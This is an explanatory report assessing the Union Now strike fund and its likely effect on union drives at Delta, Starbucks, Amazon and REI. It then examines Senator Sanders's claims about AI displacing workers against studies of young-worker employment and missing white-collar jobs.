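Most American strikers cannot collect unemployment benefits, so strike pay may be their only regular income. In 2023 the United Auto Workers (UAW) promised its members $500 a week if they went on strike, according to The Conversation. Union Now does not seem to have announced any rates. The figures below are illustrative. They use the UAW's rate for strikers and invented but plausible amounts for everyone else.

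| Use of $1 million | Assumed grant | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Strike pay | $500 a week | 2,000 worker-weeks, such as 200 strikers for 10 weeks |
| Support for fired workers | $600 a week for 26 weeks | About 64 workers |
| Replacing organizers' second-job income | $300 a week for a year | About 64 organizers |

One week of strike pay for 30,000 flight attendants, roughly the number at Delta, would cost $15 million. At that rate $1 million would last about 11 hours. (Delta's flight attendants are a long way from a strike in any case. They would first need to win a union and then go through federal mediation, which can take years, so for now any grants there would go to organizers.)

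The total cost of supporting workers depends much less on the weekly amount than on how many people need it. A strike usually has to include a large part of the workforce, but ten active people can make a big difference to an organizing drive. If all ten gave up second jobs paying $300 a week, replacing that income for six months would cost $78,000. With $1 million, Union Now could support about a dozen such drives or spend it all on one strike of moderate size.

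Unions that expect large strikes save for years. The UAW had $825 million in 2023, enough for 1.65 million worker-weeks of strike pay at $500 a week. Guenther told the America's Work Force Union Podcast that her local has built up roughly $33 million from each member's monthly contribution. The local has more than 50,000 members, so if they all struck at once, the money would run out in less than two weeks. Unions therefore often call out only some of their members at a time, as the UAW did against the Detroit carmakers in autumn 2023.

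Donations are also less dependable than dues. Raising $1 million takes about 37,000 gifts of $27, the average that Sanders made famous in his 2016 campaign. Wimbish thought Union Now would probably need money from some major unions as well as from thousands of people who give small sums online to Sanders, Mamdani and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Ten thousand people giving $27 every month would bring in about $3.2 million a year. That would pay for a serious program of organizing grants and some small strikes, but would be far too little for a national strike at Amazon or Delta.

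So the most affordable parts of Nelson's plan are those least like an ordinary strike fund. Many reports called Union Now a "strike fund", though paying strikers on a large scale is the job it is least likely to be able to do.

### Earlier funds of the same kind

Nelson told Wimbish that the labor movement "hasn't had a national strike fund". That overlooks the central fund of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, whose campaigns employed hundreds of organizers. Her claim is closer to the truth today, because the UAW's fund is national but exists for the UAW's own members.

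In 1986 the AFL-CIO founded the nonprofit behind Union Plus, a more general program that offers union members discounts and other benefits, including strike benefits and help with hardship. But people who are still trying to form a union, the group Nelson most wants to reach, do not qualify.

Several charities have tried to help them on a smaller scale. Coworker.org, which supports workers whether or not they have a union, set up a fund for tech workers and then, in autumn 2021, another for employees of Apple and Netflix, as Fortune (2022) reported. That December, employees of the video-game maker Activision Blizzard created a fund for colleagues picketing over the company's handling of sexual harassment claims.

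Coworker.org later had funds for workers at Amazon, Starbucks and Google and for nurses in Asheville, North Carolina. In August 2026, Coworker Fund's *Worker Funds* listed all of these as reopening soon. Money for such funds probably comes in bursts, when a dispute is in the news, and then runs out, although Coworker.org may simply have planned to accept applications in rounds. Union Now could easily run short of money in the same way once people forget the rally.

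Union Now's closest predecessor is probably the Worker Organizer Protection Fund. Coworker.org started it in 2022 with Jobs With Justice and Unemployed Workers United, after workers won a union election at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island. The fund was meant to help workers with everyday bills, pay for fellowships for five to seven leaders and support people whose employers had retaliated against them. According to Jobs With Justice's *Launching the Worker Organizer Protection Fund*, the groups had raised nearly $2 million and wanted another $2 million by the end of the year, through a charity and a 501(c)(4).

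But the groups also planned to spend some of the money on experiments with data tools, including "geofencing", which uses phones' locations to reach people at a particular workplace, so the total is a poor guide to how much cash workers received. Nelson told Wimbish that she wanted to keep Union Now "really simple". That seems wise in this respect, because donors can judge a fund that only makes grants more easily than one that also develops software, trains leaders and runs campaigns.

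Other groups have overlapping aims. Nina Turner, a co-chair of Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, founded We Are Somebody, a nonprofit that also supports workers who are organizing or striking. The Emergency Workplace Organizing Committee, a volunteer network set up by the Democratic Socialists of America and the electrical workers' union UE, teaches people how to start a union at work. Nelson presents Union Now as an addition to this network, which mainly offers advice and training, whereas Union Now would offer income.

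None of Union Now's three kinds of grant is new. But it has better-known supporters and closer ties to national unions than the earlier charities, which could help it raise much more money.

### What Union Now has raised and granted

Union Now takes donations online through ActBlue, a payment service that most Democratic campaigns use, and by check, bank transfer and gifts of stock. These details come from Omaha Steve's *Union Now Is America's New Strike Fund* (2026), a post on the forum Democratic Underground. Few people give stock in small amounts, so the founders presumably hoped for large donors as well as small ones.

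Nelson said in April that Union Now would take four to six weeks to see how much money came in, then start sending it to workers. On that schedule, the first grants would have gone out around the end of May or in June. On 20 April Wimbish reported, citing a spokesman, that no grants were final and that several unions had expressed interest in contributing. On 30 June Nelson wrote about the fund's purpose and history but did not give a total or mention any worker who had received help.

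No later report seems to fill the gap. A fund that depends on public donations has good reason to advertise its first successful grants, so the lack of any announcement after nearly eight months is a bad sign. It does not prove that the money is unspent or that Union Now raised little. Union Now may have made grants privately, perhaps to protect workers who had not yet told their employer about the union, or it may have given its donors figures that reporters missed.

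The source of the start-up money is also unclear. People's World looked at Union Now's website in April and found neither the names of the initial funders nor those of the people who had designed the organization. This is legal and fairly common, because charities do not have to publish their donors' names, but it is awkward for a group whose best-known supporter spends much of his time attacking the hidden influence of rich donors. If unions supplied the money, some of the payments should eventually become public, because most large unions have to itemize payments of $5,000 or more in their annual reports to the Labor Department.

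LRI Online predicted that workers might never see the donations, and the only reason it gave was that "Big Labor" could not keep its hands out of the cookie jar. Nobody from Union Now seems to have replied directly. Nelson had already told Wimbish that she was keeping overhead as low as possible and that the money would go straight to workers, but this is only a promise until there are accounts to support it. The accusation also fits badly with LRI's advice to employers in retail, food service and aviation to check how vulnerable they were before Union Now became established, since they would have little reason to hurry if the money were never going to reach anyone.

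Union Now's annual tax return should settle part of this argument. Charities have to make their returns public, and a full return lists total donations, grants to individuals and leaders' pay, but not the names of donors or of the workers who got help. If Union Now keeps its accounts by calendar year, its 2026 return is due in May 2027, or six months later if it requests an extension.

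## Does paying organizers and strikers help unions win?

Union Now's founders believe that companies often win labor disputes by waiting, because they can go without a contract for much longer than workers can go without pay. If so, giving workers money should help unions win some disputes they would otherwise lose. Nelson told Wimbish that the lack of such support is "a fundamental roadblock to organizing". That is plausible, but workers at Delta, Starbucks, Amazon and REI, whose campaigns were among those featured at the launch, have kept going for years, and lack of money isn't clearly the main obstacle at any of them.

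### How a grant could change the outcome

Suppose a barista normally earns and spends $400 a week and has $1,000 in savings. Her savings last two and a half weeks if she strikes without pay, and ten weeks if she gets $300 a week in strike pay. A company that loses money every week may give in before then, and one that knows the union has a strike fund may settle without a strike. But this depends on the strike costing the company something. If other staff keep the store open, a longer strike may not put any more pressure on the company.

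Unlike strike pay, grants to organizers pay for time they can use to talk to coworkers and collect signatures. Grants to fired workers keep experienced people in the campaign and may reassure other workers. A grant could therefore help a union win a vote even if strike pay did little to win a contract.

### Delta: about 14,500 signatures in a year

Delta's flight attendants have to organize under the Railway Labor Act, a 1926 law that covers railroads and airlines. The National Mediation Board runs union elections under that law. According to its *Overview & FAQ*, a union must submit signed cards from at least half of a "craft or class", which means everyone at the company who does the same kind of job. The NLRB requires only 30 percent, and the group can be as small as the staff of one coffee shop.

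The cards also expire after a year. Delta has about 29,000 flight attendants, so the union needs roughly 14,500 valid cards, or about 280 new ones every week for a year. A campaign that collected 200 a week would never reach the threshold unless people signed again. To win an election, the union needs a majority of the votes cast. If it loses, it generally has to wait a year before applying again, according to the Teamsters' *Election Process Under the Railway Labor Act* (2026).

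The current campaign to unionize Delta's flight attendants began in November 2022, according to a Reuters report by Shepardson. In September 2026 the campaign was still asking flight attendants for cards on its website, Delta AFA, and the union had not won an election by December. Previous drives go back to the 1990s. Victory is possible, since union supporters lost by 328 votes out of about 18,800 in 2010.

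Money could help organizers collect cards. Flight attendants work irregular schedules out of many airports, so finding them takes a lot of unpaid time. If $1 million replaced the second-job income of 64 organizers for a year, each would need to collect four or five cards a week, which sounds feasible. But the campaign already has a national union behind it, so a lack of money may not be what is holding it back.

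Delta's pay is a more obvious obstacle. Guenthner (2026), in *Feds should not control what flight attendants can hear from Delta*, notes that the airline's flight attendants get higher base pay and profit-sharing than unionized crews at American and United. They have also had raises five years in a row, while crews elsewhere waited years for new contracts. Guenthner runs Workers for Opportunity, a group that campaigns against union power, but flight attendants have good reason to take this argument seriously. He estimates that dues would bring the union $17 million a year, or nearly $600 per person. Union supporters can reply that Delta pays well partly to keep unions out. Delta's pilots are unionized, which shows that a successful airline can have a union.

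Supporters also accuse Delta of intimidation. *Warren, Markey Urge Delta Air Lines CEO to Remain Neutral*, from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, cited a flight attendant who said Delta forbade trainees to discuss a union on the aircraft and encouraged them to report colleagues who mentioned one. The senators also objected to emails reportedly warning that signing cards would cause "inner turmoil". Delta told Reuters that it has a strict policy of non-interference and respects every employee's choice.

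The senators think the law requires Delta to stay neutral, because it says an airline may not "interfere with, influence, or coerce" employees in choosing a representative. Guenthner thinks Delta may present facts about pay and contracts as long as it doesn't threaten anyone. He is probably closer to how the law works in practice. The National Mediation Board's examples of interference include surveillance, interrogation and firings, but not ordinary argument. However, the board normally investigates only after the votes have been counted, so a trainee who is afraid to talk gets little help during the campaign, and a grant wouldn't solve that problem.

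### Starbucks: hundreds of votes and one long strike

Brisack, who supports Union Now, has also described how the Starbucks organizers in Buffalo lost their early confidence. In 2021 they thought their numbers would protect them. Their committee grew from 50 to more than 100 workers within a week, and they believed Starbucks would fire people only if it could single out a few leaders.

At first they seemed to be right. Starbucks sent executives and managers to Buffalo to talk workers out of unionizing, but the union still won two of three elections there on 9 December. In the following weeks the organizers were in touch with workers at about 200 stores. Then, in February 2022, Starbucks began firing workers, starting in Memphis.

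Starbucks said the Memphis workers had broken safety and security rules, partly by letting journalists into the store after closing. A federal judge ordered the company to rehire them that August, about six months after it fired them. A 26-week grant would have covered nearly the whole wait. This is the best case for Union Now's money, because the workers' need was severe and temporary. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in the same dispute and made such orders harder to get, so workers fired today may wait longer.

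It is less clear that a fund would have changed the wider campaign. The union won hundreds of elections without one, and nearly all of the 700 or so stores that have voted for it did so after the Memphis firings. Those firings no doubt scared off some workers elsewhere, and a well-publicized fund might have persuaded a few of them to continue.

Since then it has not been able to turn those votes into a contract. In December 2023 Starbucks promised to reach an agreement by the end of 2024, according to Fortune's *Starbucks union members authorize strike on Red Cup Day* (2025). The company missed that deadline after replacing the chief executive who had made the promise. Talks stalled, and on 13 November 2025 the baristas began an open-ended strike.

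*Starbucks workers rise up in Red Cup Rebellion* (Lamkin, 2026) puts the strike at about 4,500 baristas in more than 130 cities, while *Starbucks Workers Are Calling for a Nationwide Boycott* (Progressive International, 2026) gives 3,000 in 100 cities. Both sources sympathize with the union, and by either count most of the 12,000 unionized baristas did not strike. Starbucks told ABC News (2025) that 99 percent of its stores stayed open on the first day. The strike later grew but wound down early in 2026 without a contract.

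The strike is the closest test of Nelson's claim, though a rough one. Starbucks Workers United, the baristas' union, already collects donations for its own strike fund. Paying 4,500 strikers $500 a week would cost $2.25 million a week, so Union Now could have helped them hold out a little longer, but at great expense. It could not have put strikers in the thousands of stores that have no union. Starbucks has about 10,000 company-run stores in the United States and roughly 6,000 licensed stores run by other businesses. Only about 6 or 7 percent of the company-run stores have a union, so Starbucks can survive a long strike fairly comfortably.

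For this reason I would expect money to do more good by helping to organize additional stores. 

The union is still adding several stores a month, but at five a month it would take more than 70 years to reach half of the company-run stores. Staff turnover makes this harder. A Chicago store voted 16 to 4 for the union in May, and in a store that small, half a dozen departures can remove much of the union's support.

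Cash also can't easily replace health insurance, which is what some baristas value most about the job. Lupe Gutierrez, a single mother who has worked at Starbucks for ten years, told Lamkin that most of her coworkers were there for the insurance, even though her own premium had risen from $275 to $400 a month.

The two sides met in April 2026 for their first negotiations in a year. The union promptly accused Starbucks of going back on seven points it had agreed to, according to Bloomberg Law's *Starbucks Labor Talks Get Rocky Start With New Union Complaint* (2026). In August the union called a boycott, which the AFL-CIO joined, and on 17 November baristas walked out again. The baristas want starting pay of $17 an hour, annual raises of 4 percent and at least three people on the floor at all times.

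During the 2025 strike, Starbucks said that it already provided an average of more than $30 an hour in pay and benefits, that the union represented only 4 percent of its employees, and that the union had walked away from the talks, according to the Congressional Labor Caucus' *More than 100 lawmakers push Starbucks to resume union negotiations*. Because the $30 figure includes benefits, it doesn't show whether Starbucks meets the demand for a $17 starting wage. In 2026 the company again said it was committed to productive bargaining, according to Fresh Cup's *Almost Five Years After First Starbucks Unionized, Workers Call For Boycott*.

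### Amazon: more than four years without negotiations

Workers at JFK8, Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island, have not yet begun to negotiate pay. They voted for the Amazon Labor Union in 2022, and the company has contested the result since. On 1 April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Amazon must negotiate with the union, which represents some 5,000 workers, according to Reuters' *Amazon must negotiate with Staten Island warehouse workers, NLRB says* (2026).

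Smith (2026) reported in *NLRB Orders Amazon to Bargain Despite Company's Objections* that an Amazon spokesperson called the union's certification "wrong on the facts and the law". Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can Contest NYC Union in Court After NLRB Decision* (2026) explained that the NLRB's ruling gave Amazon its first chance to challenge the election in court. The case is now before the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the NLRB has asked the judges to reject Amazon's challenge, according to Law360's *NLRB Says Amazon's Union Vote Challenges Fall Short*. Bhutani reported in *NLRB Orders Amazon to Bargain With Teamsters at San Francisco Facility* that Amazon is also appealing a second order, which covers a warehouse in San Francisco.

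Money cannot speed up an appeals court. The Amazon Labor Union joined the Teamsters in 2024, so it already has access to lawyers and a strike fund. Its biggest practical problem may be turnover. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See*, published in The New York Times in 2021, put turnover among the company's hourly workers at about 150 percent a year. If turnover at JFK8 is similar, most of the people who voted in 2022 have left, and the union has to keep winning over their replacements without a contract to show them. Grants for organizers could help it do that, especially if workers are as tired as Jerome Sloss said at the rally.

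### REI: eleven stores and no first contract

Four years after REI's SoHo store voted for a union, Steve Buckley told the rally that he and his coworkers still had no first contract. REI is a consumer cooperative with a progressive reputation, so its workers might have expected an easier time. Besides the firings and layoffs, Buckley accused REI of watching and harassing union leaders. None of the eleven stores seems to have announced a contract by December 2026.

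In 2022 REI said it respected employees' right to choose a union but didn't think one was needed or beneficial. It made that case in a podcast for employees. Brisack recalls that executives on the podcast shared their pronouns and acknowledged Native land before urging a vote against the union.

Grants could help workers who lost their jobs, and a few months of income might keep an experienced organizer involved. But eleven stores are a small part of REI, so the company, like Starbucks, can keep most of its business running during a strike. REI's customers are also its members and vote for its board, so workers can apply pressure without relying on strike pay.

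### What research on strikes can show

No published study seems to have measured what outside grants do for American union drives. The closest evidence concerns unemployment benefits, which a few states pay to strikers. New York and New Jersey have done so for years, and Washington and Oregon joined them in January 2026. *Strikers and Subsidies* (Hutchens, Lipsky and Stern, 1989) compared states with different rules and found more strikes where strikers could get generous unemployment benefits. This suggests that income during a strike makes workers more willing to walk out, but it doesn't show whether they are more likely to win.

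Employers have also used money to withstand strikes. From 1958 to 1978, American airlines had a mutual aid pact under which those still flying compensated any airline whose workers were on strike. *Airline Strike Insurance* (Unterberger and Koziara, 1975) concluded that the pact made strikes longer. So money seems to help either side hold out.

Workers who strike for longer don't necessarily win more. McConnell (1989), in *Strikes, Wages, and Private Information*, studied American contract negotiations from the 1970s and early 1980s and found that wages were about 3 percent lower after a strike of 100 days. The longer strikes may not have caused the lower wages, because strikes may last longest at companies that can't or won't pay more. Massenkoff and Wilmers (2024), in *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions*, found that strikes since the 1980s have not raised strikers' pay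 on average, though some may have prevented cuts.

There is better evidence that law affects the result. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy (1999), in *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages*, studied large private-sector negotiations in Canada from 1967 to 1993, when some provinces banned employers from replacing strikers and others didn't. The bans were associated with higher wages and with more frequent and longer strikes. American employers may permanently replace workers who strike over pay, though not those who strike over unfair labor practices. Strike pay doesn't protect workers from being replaced.

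Comparing well-funded strikes with poorly funded ones wouldn't show whether the money helps unions win. Unions with large funds tend to be older and bigger, have members who are hard to replace, and time their strikes carefully. They would probably win more often even if their strike pay were lower.

Union Now could produce better evidence itself. If it has more suitable applicants than it can fund, it could choose some of them by lottery, then compare how many cards the funded and unfunded campaigns collected and how often they won elections and contracts. Some applicants would find this unfair, but they might prefer it to losing out to a better-connected campaign.

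### Can money make up for weak labor law?

Critics on the left could reasonably argue that Union Now is trying to solve a legal problem with donations. The law doesn't fine companies for violations or require them to reach an agreement, so donors could support workers for years and only give the company more time to stall.

Workers at an Amazon warehouse near Vancouver got a union contract under a different law. In July 2025 the authorities in British Columbia found that Amazon had broken labor law so flagrantly that a fair vote was impossible, and they certified the union Unifor without one. When the two sides couldn't agree on a contract, an arbitrator imposed one on 16 November 2026, according to Gruenberg (2026), in *Starbucks and Amazon workers step up campaigns as holidays approach*, citing the Associated Press. That was about 16 months after certification, while negotiations at JFK8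 haven't started after more than four years.

But legal protection has limits too, because a law that can force a company to accept a contract can't easily stop it from leaving. In January 2025 Amazon announced that it would close all its warehouses in Quebec, where workers at one of them had recently unionized and could have obtained a contract through arbitration. Amazon said the closures were about costs and had nothing to do with the union.

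Union Now's supporters can reply that workers need both money and better laws, but that only money is available soon. Neither Congress nor the NLRB's new majority looks likely to strengthen workers' protections, and workers who lose their jobs in the meantime still have to pay rent.

This is a good defense of the grants for fired workers and a fairly good one of the grants for organizers, but it is less convincing for strike pay at large companies. California's experience suggests that getting a first contract is harder than winning an election. *State of the Unions*, by McBride, Zepeda-Millán and colleagues, reports that unions there won 80 percent of the elections held on their petitions in 2025, but half the units formed in 2024 still had no first contract by spring 2026.

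Weak enforcement also makes grants more expensive. McBride and colleagues found that the NLRB took an average of 22 days longer in 2025 to close California cases that went to a vote. A delay that long would add about $9,400 to the cost of supporting ten organizers at $300 a week each. At JFK8, nobody can say how many years of support to budget for. If the law sent stalled negotiations to an arbitrator after a fixed period, Union Now could estimate how long workers would need support and ask donors for enough to cover it.

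## Is AI taking workers' jobs, as Sanders warns?

AI has probably already left some young Americans without a first office job, mainly because employers are hiring fewer beginners. The mass job losses that Sanders warns about have not happened. Most of his warnings concern the next ten years, so 2026 data can't refute them, but he overstates several of the figures he uses to support them.

### Sanders's argument

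Sanders made his case in the interview with Fuller after the rally and in a Fox News op-ed the same week. His premise is that AI can replace workers in general, whereas earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work. When tractors put farmhands out of work, many of them could move to factories, because tractors couldn't do factory work. If AI and robots can do the next job too, displaced workers may have nowhere to go. Sanders quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as calling AI "a general labor substitute for humans".

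He also writes that OpenAI's mission is to build systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Those words are in the company's charter, but the mission stated there is to make sure such systems benefit everyone. Sanders evidently doesn't believe that part, but he should have mentioned it.

The next step is about motive. AI doesn't take a salary, need health care or form a union, so Sanders thinks any business would prefer it to a person. He says companies could cut their labor costs by 80 to 90 percent, for which he gives no source. The savings would go to the owners, as he thinks most gains already do. His committee staff argued in Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) that since 1973 productivity has risen by 150 percent while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. (Weekly pay also falls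 when people work shorter hours, so this comparison makes the trend look somewhat worse than it was.)

Since April, AI companies have given Sanders better evidence that they aim to replace workers. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it implied in a filing that its potential market was worth $40 trillion a year, based largely on the earnings of the world's knowledge workers. It had also published three economic scenarios. In the most extreme, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Both details come from *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, a left-wing opinion piece in In These Times. A company selling shares has reason to exaggerate what its product can replace, and Anthropic's mildest scenario resembles the arrival of the internet. Even so, it is hard to argue that Sanders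 invented the goal of replacing workers.

Sanders doesn't think the harm is inevitable, and he told Fuller he would welcome a 20-hour week at full pay. That would double the cost of an hour's work, so an employer would break even only if each worker produced twice as much per hour. If AI raised output that much, the company could shorten the week, lower its prices, or lay off the workers it no longer needs. Sanders's concern is who benefits, because he expects owners to choose layoffs unless unions or Congress stop them.

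Many economists would object to Sanders's starting point. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, labor economist Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, although he expects unpleasant disruption and falling wages for some workers. He argues that somebody has to buy the extra output, and that people who save money on one thing usually spend it on another, which creates work elsewhere. This argument depends on enough work remaining that people do better than machines, or that customers would rather have a person do. Sanders effectively denies this with his claim about general substitution, and nobody can settle the question from current employment data.

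### Nearly 100 million jobs in ten years

Sanders's highest estimate of job losses comes from a report his committee staff published in October 2025. It estimates that AI and automation could replace up to 97 million American jobs within ten years, including those of 89 percent of fast food and counter workers, 64 percent of accountants and 47 percent of truck drivers, according to Sanders's *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. That would be roughly three in five of the country's about 159 million jobs.

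The staff got these numbers by asking ChatGPT to estimate how many jobs AI would displace, based on catalogued descriptions of each job, as the labor-law blog OnLabor explained. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* also reported that staff had asked the chatbot for predictions. The press release disclosed the use of ChatGPT but called the method "a ChatGPT-based model", which makes it sound more like an economic model than it was.

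A chatbot can describe quite well which tasks a machine might do, but it has no special knowledge of how many restaurants will buy the machine, what it will cost or whether customers will accept it. Its estimates might also change with the wording of the question. A count of replaced jobs also leaves out any new ones. The 97 million figure is therefore very weak evidence, and Sanders would do better to drop it.

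The consulting firm McKinsey used a more conventional method and reached a far lower estimate. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect about 11 million workers to need a new occupation over the next decade, with a range from 6 million to 16 million. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but that only about one in seven of the workers who have to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining. This too is a forecast, from a firm that sells advice on AI, and it counts people who need to change occupation rather than every job that a machine could replace. Still, it suggests that millions of workers could be in serious trouble even if far fewer than 97 million lose their jobs.

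Some of Sanders's critics overstated the opposite case. The Lexington Institute's *Senator Sanders' Doom Campaign on AI and Jobs* said there was no real-world evidence for his claims and that the job losses people had predicted since ChatGPT appeared had not occurred. By then a group at Stanford had already published some evidence that AI was hurting young workers.

### The 16 percent fall for young workers

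In the April op-ed, Sanders said a Stanford paper had found a 16 percent decline in employment for younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. AI exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform or assist with, and is not a forecast of job loss. It is high for programmers and customer service agents and low for nursing aides.

Sanders's 16 percent figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) and is a relative decline. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with workers of the same age in the least exposed ones, after adjusting for how each company was doing overall. The number of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and September 2025, and the 16 percent also includes job growth that they missed out on. Sanders left out the word "relative", so most readers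 would take him to mean that 16 of every 100 such jobs had gone.

In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data up to June and a simpler measure. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026 in the more exposed occupations and 110 in the less exposed ones. The new headline figure is 19 percent, because 89 is 19 percent less than 110. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

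The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers, far more than the government's monthly household survey reaches. Payroll records also don't rely on anyone's memory. But the sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and occupations highly exposed to AI to represent the whole country.

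Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent, so these occupations as a whole did not collapse. Young workers lost ground because employers hired fewer of them, not because they left or lost their jobs more often. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do tasks for them. Young workers did not see similar losses where people mostly use Claude to help them do the tasks themselves.

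Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn from years on the job. New graduates have mostly book knowledge, which would explain the age pattern, but this is still a hypothesis.

Allowing for education weakens the result. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026.

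| Differences between occupations that the estimate allows for | Relative change |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

The last estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. It is hard to know whether to adjust for education. If AI mainly affects graduates' jobs because they involve so much writing and analysis, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if graduates' prospects got worse for some other reason, the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect. A similar gap appears among jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence that AI is responsible.

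Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the two groups already differed in some ways before ChatGPT, and that the gaps were smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, says that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. Sanders's 16 percent was an estimate of this kind. He could now cite a larger and simpler figure if he explained that it was a comparison and that the study doesn't prove AI caused the gap.

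### Why other studies find so little

If AI were keeping recent graduates out of work, their unemployment rate might have risen in the summer of 2026. Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that the year's graduates could face the highest unemployment in years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the household survey behind the official unemployment rate to compare June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years, and recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. It found no significant rise in any of these comparisons. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

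This is more compatible with the Stanford study than it seems. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but now works in a shop doesn't count as unemployed, yet there is one fewer young programmer on a payroll. The household survey is also much smaller, so it could easily miss a modest effect on such a narrow age group.

The Budget Lab at Yale University studied workers of all ages. In 2025 it found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed remarkably steady since ChatGPT's launch, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 2026 analysis still found no clear link between AI use and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a similar overall picture, with total employment in their data rising by about 6 percent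 from November 2022 to June 2026 and even the most exposed fifth of occupations growing by 4 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their employment could fall sharply without changing the total much.

Other researchers have found weaker hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford. Hyman and colleagues also found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, which would be a more direct harm than the Stanford study found.

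Few American workers say that AI has taken their job. In the summer of 2026 the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 3 percent said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), while about 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion or advance in some other way. Even 3 percent would be nearly 5 million people if the survey represented all American workers. But some respondents may be wrong about why they lost their job, and the survey could not count jobs that employers never advertised.

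### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. The institute's researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

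The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment to 2026. The trend would put it at about 33.4 million jobs, roughly 1.5 million more than the actual number of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by only about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The remainder of the gap is jobs that would have been added if the earlier trend had continued.

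Nobody knows how many white-collar jobs there would have been without AI, so an estimate like this depends heavily on which years set the trend. Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, used 2015 to 2019 in *Three Million Missing Jobs* and got about twice as many. Growth in those years was a steady 1.9 percent a year, whereas a trend that starts in 2005 includes the financial crisis. The two estimates don't seem to cover exactly the same jobs, but the choice of years probably explains much of the difference.

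The main white-collar industries added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and then lost an average of 19,000 a month, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). But a Burning Glass analysis cited in Guastella's *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (2026) suggests that people without a degree may have their best job market in years.

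Three possible causes of the change emerged within about a year and a half. Technology companies and other employers of office workers had hired heavily during the pandemic, and in 2022 many decided they had too many staff. From March 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to above 5 percent, which made borrowing expensive and investors less patient with companies that were growing without profits. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. All three would lead the same companies to hire fewer junior staff, so it's impossible to tell from the number of jobs alone which one was responsible.

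The timing counts against AI as the original cause of the fall in job postings. According to a Brookings review of the research, postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this fits rising interest rates better. The economist Liya Palagashvili made the same point about hiring in written testimony to Sanders's committee.

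Later events are harder to explain without AI. Interest rates peaked in 2023, but the gap for young workers kept widening into mid-2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall wasn't just the end of a pandemic boom. Burning Glass and RAISE US also report that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings has recently been 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed.

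Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) pointed out that white-collar industries kept increasing their output while cutting jobs. One would expect this if AI made each worker more productive, but also if the companies had hired people they didn't need.

The causes can also work together. A company under pressure from high interest rates can use AI to save money, or at least as a respectable explanation for cuts it wanted to make anyway. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has put a lot of money into AI, called AI a convenient scapegoat because until December 2025 it "was not actually good enough" to do the jobs companies were cutting. He may be exaggerating, but even if AI can't yet do a job, a manager can stop hiring because she expects it to do the work next year.

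Most likely, interest rates and overhiring started the white-collar decline, and AI has since become an important reason it continues, especially for beginners. No one knows how much of the 1.5 million is due to AI.

### Will AI do most office work by 2027?

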